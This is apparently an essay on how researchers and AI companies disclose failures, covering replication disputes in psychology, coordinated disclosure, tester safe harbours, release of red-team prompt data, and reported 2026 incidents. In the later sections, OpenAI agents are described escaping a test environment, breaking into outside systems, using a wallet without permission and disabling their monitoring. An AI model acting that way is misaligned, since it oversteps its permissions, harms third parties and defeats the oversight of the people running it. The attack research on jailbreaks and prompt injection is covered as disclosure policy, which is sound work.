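There seems to be no direct evidence on whether publicly breaking defences makes machine learning researchers share less or more. A simple study could match all the researchers whose defences critics broke in the large published reviews with researchers whose similar defences nobody attacked, and compare how often each group released code in the following years. For now, the best evidence concerns reputation and comes mainly from psychologists.

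Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists descriptions of a finding that had failed to replicate. Those who imagined the finding was their own expected more damage to their reputation than scientists thought a colleague would suffer. The study also found that admitting having been wrong did less harm to an author's reputation than not admitting it.

Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) put similar questions to 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and reacted to a failed replication than by whether the original result was true. They also preferred a scientist with dull but reliable results to one with exciting but doubtful results, although the researchers surveyed believed the second would have a better career.

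That last answer is a reason for caution about both studies. The participants judged imaginary people and may have given the answer they thought was right. A hiring committee with fifty applications might judge differently when one applicant's name comes up beside the word "broken". Researchers seem to know that what they admire differs from what gets rewarded, and someone deciding whether to release code will think about the rewards.

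However, records of real careers are consistent with the surveys. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) compared the earlier publications of authors who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by others. Citations to each earlier publication fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2017) found that citations to scientists' earlier work dropped by about 10% after a retraction, and that famous scientists had a larger drop than others only if the cause was misconduct.

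A retraction is much worse than a failed robustness claim, so these figures probably overstate the usual loss from a break. People who report their own errors may also differ in other ways. Their errors may have been more innocent, for instance. Still, the two surveys and the study by Lu and colleagues suggest that the response to a failure, which the author controls, matters a good deal.

Researchers decide whether to share before anything has happened, so the model of sharing uses the loss they expect. If Fetterman and Sassenberg are right, researchers overestimate that loss. Some would withhold code as a result, and gentler criticism would help them only if they noticed it. It might help more if senior researchers whose defences have failed said how that affected their careers. Mądry's group and several others have both built and broken defences, so there are people who could do this.

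Researchers still rarely admit errors in public. In 2021 Julia Rohrer and colleagues collected statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own findings, and surveyed scientists in several fields. They found that such doubts were common but seldom entered the public record.

### Psychology's quarrel over tone

Psychologists have already argued about most of this. In 2014 a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* reported attempts to replicate well-known experiments. One was a study by Simone Schnall of the University of Cambridge, which had found that people led to think about cleanliness judged moral offences less severely. The replication used several times as many participants and found no effect. Brent Donnellan, one of the replicators, called the outcome an "epic fail" on a blog and later expressed regret for the phrase. Schnall complained of being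 treated like a suspect with no right to a defence. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who supported her, called the replicators "shameless little bullies".

Schnall had supplied her materials and approved the plan in advance, but she had no chance to examine the results and respond to them in the same issue. She thought the new participants had judged so severely from the start that no difference could have shown up, and the replicators disagreed.

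In *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that replicators send the original author a detailed plan and allow a fixed time for comments. They could reject the author's suggestions but would have to explain why, and the journal's reviewers would see the correspondence. Kahneman argued that small details can change how people behave in an experiment and that a published description never includes all of them, so replicators need the original author's knowledge.

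Other psychologists, including Andrew Wilson, replied that this was a fault in the papers. They argued that if an experiment works only when its inventor is consulted, the inventor should have written down more. Kahneman's critics also worried that authors could use the rules to delay or discourage anyone who doubted their findings.

Kahneman's argument for consulting the original researchers is much weaker in machine learning when the code is public, because the code contains the details. Carlini's team could attack InstaHide without asking anyone how it worked. When the code is private, Kahneman's argument is as strong as it was in psychology, and a critic who rebuilds a defence without consulting its designers risks getting it wrong. In either case, writing to the designers helps catch the critic's own mistakes, which is why Tramèr and colleagues did it in 2020.

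The dispute resumed in September 2016, when a draft column by Susan Fiske of Princeton, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. Fiske wrote that online critics were attacking people's careers and characters without editors or reviewers to restrain them, and called some of their behaviour "methodological terrorism". She said students were leaving research and assistant professors were afraid to come up for tenure. She named nobody and gave no figures, so readers could not check how common this was.

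The statistician Andrew Gelman replied that critics used blogs because journals had made it so difficult to publish corrections, and that established researchers were upset at losing control of the discussion. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni denied that the field had a problem with tone, and thought unreliable results were a much larger problem. Uri Simonsohn, who writes the blog *Data Colada* with two colleagues, took the complaint more seriously. He advised critics to describe an error instead of labelling it, to avoid guessing at motives, and to contact the authors before publishing. Carlini's InstaHide post mostly describes errors instead of labelling them, but it guesses at motives where it explains the sign flips. Corrections like his tend to follow when a critic does not contact the authors first.

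In a case from the same month, two coauthors were treated very differently after their finding was challenged. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had reported, from 42 participants, that standing in an expansive posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. A later study with 200 participants failed to confirm either effect. Carney announced in September 2016 that she no longer believed in the effect, and many psychologists praised her. Cuddy, whose talk on the subject had made her famous, continued to defend part of the finding, faced years of online criticism, and left her post at Harvard in 2017. This contrast fits the surveys on admitting error, but the two women's responses can't explain all of it, because Carney already had tenure and Cuddy did not, and Cuddy had been the public face of the work.

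Fiske's published column left out the word "terrorism". Some psychologists set up a moderated online group with civility rules, while others stayed in forums without them. More of the argument also moved into journals. A growing number of journals agreed to accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results, and in 2018 Fiske's association started a journal that regularly publishes large replications. In 2024 Simine Vazire, who had criticized the field's methods on a blog for years, became editor of *Psychological Science*, which now checks whether authors' data and code reproduce their results.

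Data sharing in psychology increased during these years of harsh criticism. Hardwicke and colleagues found raw data available for about 2% of a random sample of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017. In a similar sample from 2022, the figure was 14%. New journal rules and public archives explain much of the increase, and it might have been larger if the critics had been kinder, but any deterrent effect was too weak to prevent it. Criticism could still have driven some people out, but nobody knows how many because a survey of published articles can't include those who left.

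## When to publish failures of deployed systems

When a company's model fails, it can harm customers, who usually cannot inspect or repair it. The stakes therefore go beyond authors' reputations, which were the main concern in the quarrels over tone in psychology and machine learning. A researcher who publishes the flaw warns customers but also teaches attackers how to exploit it. If the researcher waits, customers keep using a product that others may already know how to abuse.

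Testers also depend on the company. A critic who breaks an academic defence can run a private copy, but most people who test a commercial chatbot use an account that the company can close. Outsiders never learn about some failures because only the company has the records of what its model did.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has a standard procedure for publishing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells those responsible for the software first and publishes after an agreed or reasonable delay.

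The finder first confirms the flaw and sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor's engineers reproduce it and rate its severity, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The two sides then agree on a publication date, and the vendor starts writing a patch. If other companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can send them the report. Finally, the vendor releases the patch, the finder publishes, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, where users of the software can check whether they are affected.

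Without a deadline, a vendor could save money by never fixing anything. The CERT center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, as Carlini's team did with OpenAI. In each case, the finder assumes the vendor can repair the product in time.

### Where the procedure fits models badly

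Weaknesses in AI models are often hard to fix. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), written after a July 2022 workshop of company staff, academics, lawyers and officials, explains that removing a weakness may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and may not work. Companies are therefore more likely to leave a model online with a flaw they know about.

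Suppose a researcher finds a kind of prompt that gets harmful answers from a chatbot. The company can block the exact wording within days, but the underlying weakness may still be there after 90 days. Carlini's rule, to wait if the owner can fix the system for everyone, is unclear when the owner can fix only part of it. A reasonable compromise is to wait until the company has had time to add what protection it can, then publish a description of the weakness without the working prompts.

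One flaw may also affect many vendors. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that prompts they had computed on models with public weights also worked on several commercial chatbots. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but nobody could tell every company that had built a product on those public models, or recall copies of the weights.

Testers and companies may disagree about what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer. People wear them for ordinary reasons, so it is unclear whether this is an attack, a defect or normal use. Companies that pay for reports need a rule for which ones to accept. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check, but it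 excludes a method that works 1% of the time, which would hijack 100 users if an attacker tried it on 10,000.

The workshop's participants thought that existing security procedures were broad enough to cover most flaws in models, as long as security staff got help from machine learning specialists. Many also stressed that companies should not have to tell the public about every weakness.

### Protection for people who test

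In early 2024, the main AI companies' terms of service prohibited most tests that reveal how a model misbehaves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave.) Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

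Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delay sensitive results, show them only to close contacts, or choose to study milder flaws. They rely on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. As they admit, this evidence leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred, so it may understate the problem.

Testers also face legal risks. In the United States, companies can sue people for unauthorised access to a computer or for getting round technical protection on copyrighted work. Musser and colleagues doubt that the main anti-hacking law covers many attacks on models, since the attacker often needs no unauthorised access, but a doctoral student could hardly afford a lawsuit to settle the question.

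Longpre and colleagues ask companies for a safe harbour consisting of two promises. A company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy, and it would not suspend their accounts, or would restore them after a transparent appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users. If they came across private data, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, because a company with that power could withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power when the proposal was published.

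Longpre and colleagues argue that claiming to be a researcher would not protect criminals, because protection would depend on what people had done, which a court can examine afterwards. This works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, which a company has to decide on quickly. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofit organisations could vouch for testers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

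*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, covers what should happen after somebody reports a flaw. It proposes a standard report form, so that companies can reproduce and sort reports quickly, and disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and include a safe harbour. It also proposes a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns, which would help with flaws like the one Zou's team found. Otherwise, a small company that builds on someone else's model may never hear of such a flaw.

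Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left its scope unclear. Governments have done less for testers, which leaves companies to make most of the decisions about protecting them. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't clearly protect research on biased or abusive answers. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on generative AI because it thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

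### Whether to release attack data

Testers also have to decide whether to publish the inputs that worked. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 people to try to get harmful answers from the company's language models. They published 38,961 of these attempts alongside their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that organisations have strong reasons to hide the failures they find in their systems, and that the problem will get worse as models become more capable and the findings more alarming. If nobody shares what they find, the field can't agree on how to test models. The team recognised that others could use their data to train a safer model or a more harmful one. After reviewing a sample, they judged that releasing the data would do more good than harm, but they were uneasy about deciding this largely on their own and wanted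 a neutral forum to discuss it.

The strength of the case against release depends on what the data contain. People with no skill can copy a prompt that worked, and it may also work on another company's model. The model's recorded answers can be more dangerous, because accurate instructions for making a weapon still work after the company has fixed the model. Supporters of release reply that capable attackers can write their own prompts, whereas a university team designing a filter may have nothing realistic to test it on. They can also point out that old prompts become less effective as companies retrain their models, although this also makes the data less useful to defenders.

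Some attack data carry little risk from the start. The organisers of the SaTML and LLMail-Inject contests could release hundreds of thousands of attacks because the secrets and emails in them were invented. Records of attempts to get real instructions for a weapon need more care.

A middle course is to give different groups different levels of access. Everyone could read which kinds of attack the testers tried and how often each succeeded. Vetted researchers could get the prompts, and the affected companies could get the full records. The testers could publish the prompts once they no longer work on current models. Vetting is the weak point. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps people get into its access programmes, and a company that vets its own critics could exclude the harshest. Vetting also can't undo a leak; others kept sharing Microsoft's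 collection of face images after the company withdrew it.

### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Ganguli's team and the participants at the 2022 workshop both wanted a forum. Several participants from companies and government agencies said they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks on AI systems, but they knew of no network for this. Musser and colleagues found no specialised, trusted forum where organisations could share incidents with some protection, and they also blamed bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers for the lack of sharing. Ordinary security teams may also not recognise an attack on a model.

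A company that reports a failure helps its rivals avoid the same mistake but bears the embarrassment alone. If it treats its models as trade secrets, it may also fear revealing how they work. The report may also become evidence in court. Musser and colleagues noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could accuse a company of deception if it had advertised a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses.

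In 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started a scheme for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. These exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from recent documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, 21 of them Anthropic's. Companies taking part in METR's assessment in February and March 2026 shared only two more, anonymously. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

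### The cases OpenAI published

In 2026 OpenAI began regularly publishing its own failures, after others had exposed some of them. In July agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In early September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history.

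OpenAI had known about the wiki and said nothing. It later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Written rules would not necessarily have required it to disclose the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category.

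On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then decide whether to disclose it and how much more work it needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

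OpenAI also intends to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them, according to a statement in ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. In software security that would be reckless, because attackers could use the unrepaired flaw. Publishing early makes more sense when an agent misbehaves in the company's own tests, since the report contains little that attackers can use. But if the agent got into someone else's system through a weakness in it, the company needs to tell the owner before publishing.

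By 16 October, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One agent had used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay for something it needed for a task. Another had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that case had already caused a diplomatic row. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, in The Straits Times, gives the dates of the Medicare case.

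| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | After Hugging Face told it | 21 July, in OpenAI's announcement |
| Posts on the German wiki | Spring | Before outsiders reported it | 4 September, from the Nightingale Collective's report |
| Entry to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, in an email to the Australian government |
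| Payment from the wallet | 26 June | September | October, on OpenAI's page |

Much of the delay in the last two cases came before OpenAI had noticed anything. A deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part, so it would do little good without better monitoring.

### How officials and the public reacted

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and to how OpenAI broke the news. His government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened and at least 10 days after OpenAI found it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company had emailed a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". Australian companies that suffer an intrusion must report it within 72 hours, and policy experts quoted in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026)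 thought a similar rule might follow for AI companies whose products cause intrusions.

In November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review, including mandatory reporting and a new regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans to consider criminal penalties for serious misconduct. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. OpenAI was unlikely to face a penalty because it had broken no existing law.

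California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and provided mostly public information, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap shows why officials weren't content with a list the company had chosen itself.

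Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit cites the company's report that its agents could disable their monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This reply has some merit, because Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But the central accusation is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without proper safeguards while assuring people that it had them, and OpenAI can't answer that by pointing to its later reports.

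Observers outside government were kinder about the reports themselves. Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, called the framework "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but found their contents alarming.

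On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also named four organisations that would examine its safety work from inside: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential material to be cut, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

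Sydney Von Arx, who helped write the report on the wiki, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow tasks and no access to the staff's internal messages. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI responded that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's group found the wiki posts without any access because the agents had left them on a public website, but outsiders can't find failures that way when they stay inside the company.

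### Whether disclosure pays a company

A company's choice resembles that of a researcher deciding whether to share a defence. Let $D$ be the loss it suffers if it publishes a failure itself, $C$ the larger loss if somebody else exposes the failure, and $p$ the chance of that. Publishing then pays when

$$D < pC$$

Suppose a company loses $D = 3$ by publishing a failure and $C = 6$ if it stays silent and the failure is exposed. With these invented numbers, it should publish if the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance is probably above 50% for a break-in at another company, because the victim may notice. It is far lower for an agent that misbehaved in a sealed laboratory, so voluntary reporting is weakest for the failures that outsiders can't discover.

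The reactions in 2026 changed both losses. California raised $D$ for every company considering a similar publication when it quoted OpenAI's reports in court. It also raised $C$ by suing partly over what OpenAI had withheld. Australia's planned protection for those who report promptly would lower $D$, and penalties for breaking a reporting duty would raise $C$. Assessors with real access would raise $p$. On balance, officials have punished silence and delay more than openness, but a cautious lawyer could still advise a client to publish less after reading the California complaint.

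OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They may be sincere, and the duty would also serve their interests, because it would apply to their rivals too and no company would look worse than the others merely for reporting.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation lowered $D$ for individuals half a century ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

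The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. Pilots, controllers and mechanics still send in accounts of errors and near misses. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards, and publishes warnings and a searchable database. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean record for the previous five years.

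An AI reporting scheme could also use a neutral recipient. METR already serves as one on a small scale, but it can't promise companies leniency from a regulator. A California law signed in September 2025 instead requires developers of the largest models to report the most serious incidents to the state's emergency office, which keeps the reports out of public records and publishes anonymised summaries. But the same state is suing OpenAI, so companies have reason to tell the office no more than the law requires.

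Anonymity would also be harder to keep in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people work in aviation, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a rival could probably guess which one had sent a detailed report. Aviation reports also come from individuals, who may describe their employer's mistakes as well as their own. The closest equivalent would be a scheme that accepted reports from AI companies' employees without asking their employers.

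NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings. By that standard, the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would be made public, because they affected people who had never agreed to take part in a test. The confidential channel would suit failures that a company caught before they affected anyone else. Companies have the least reason to publish these failures.
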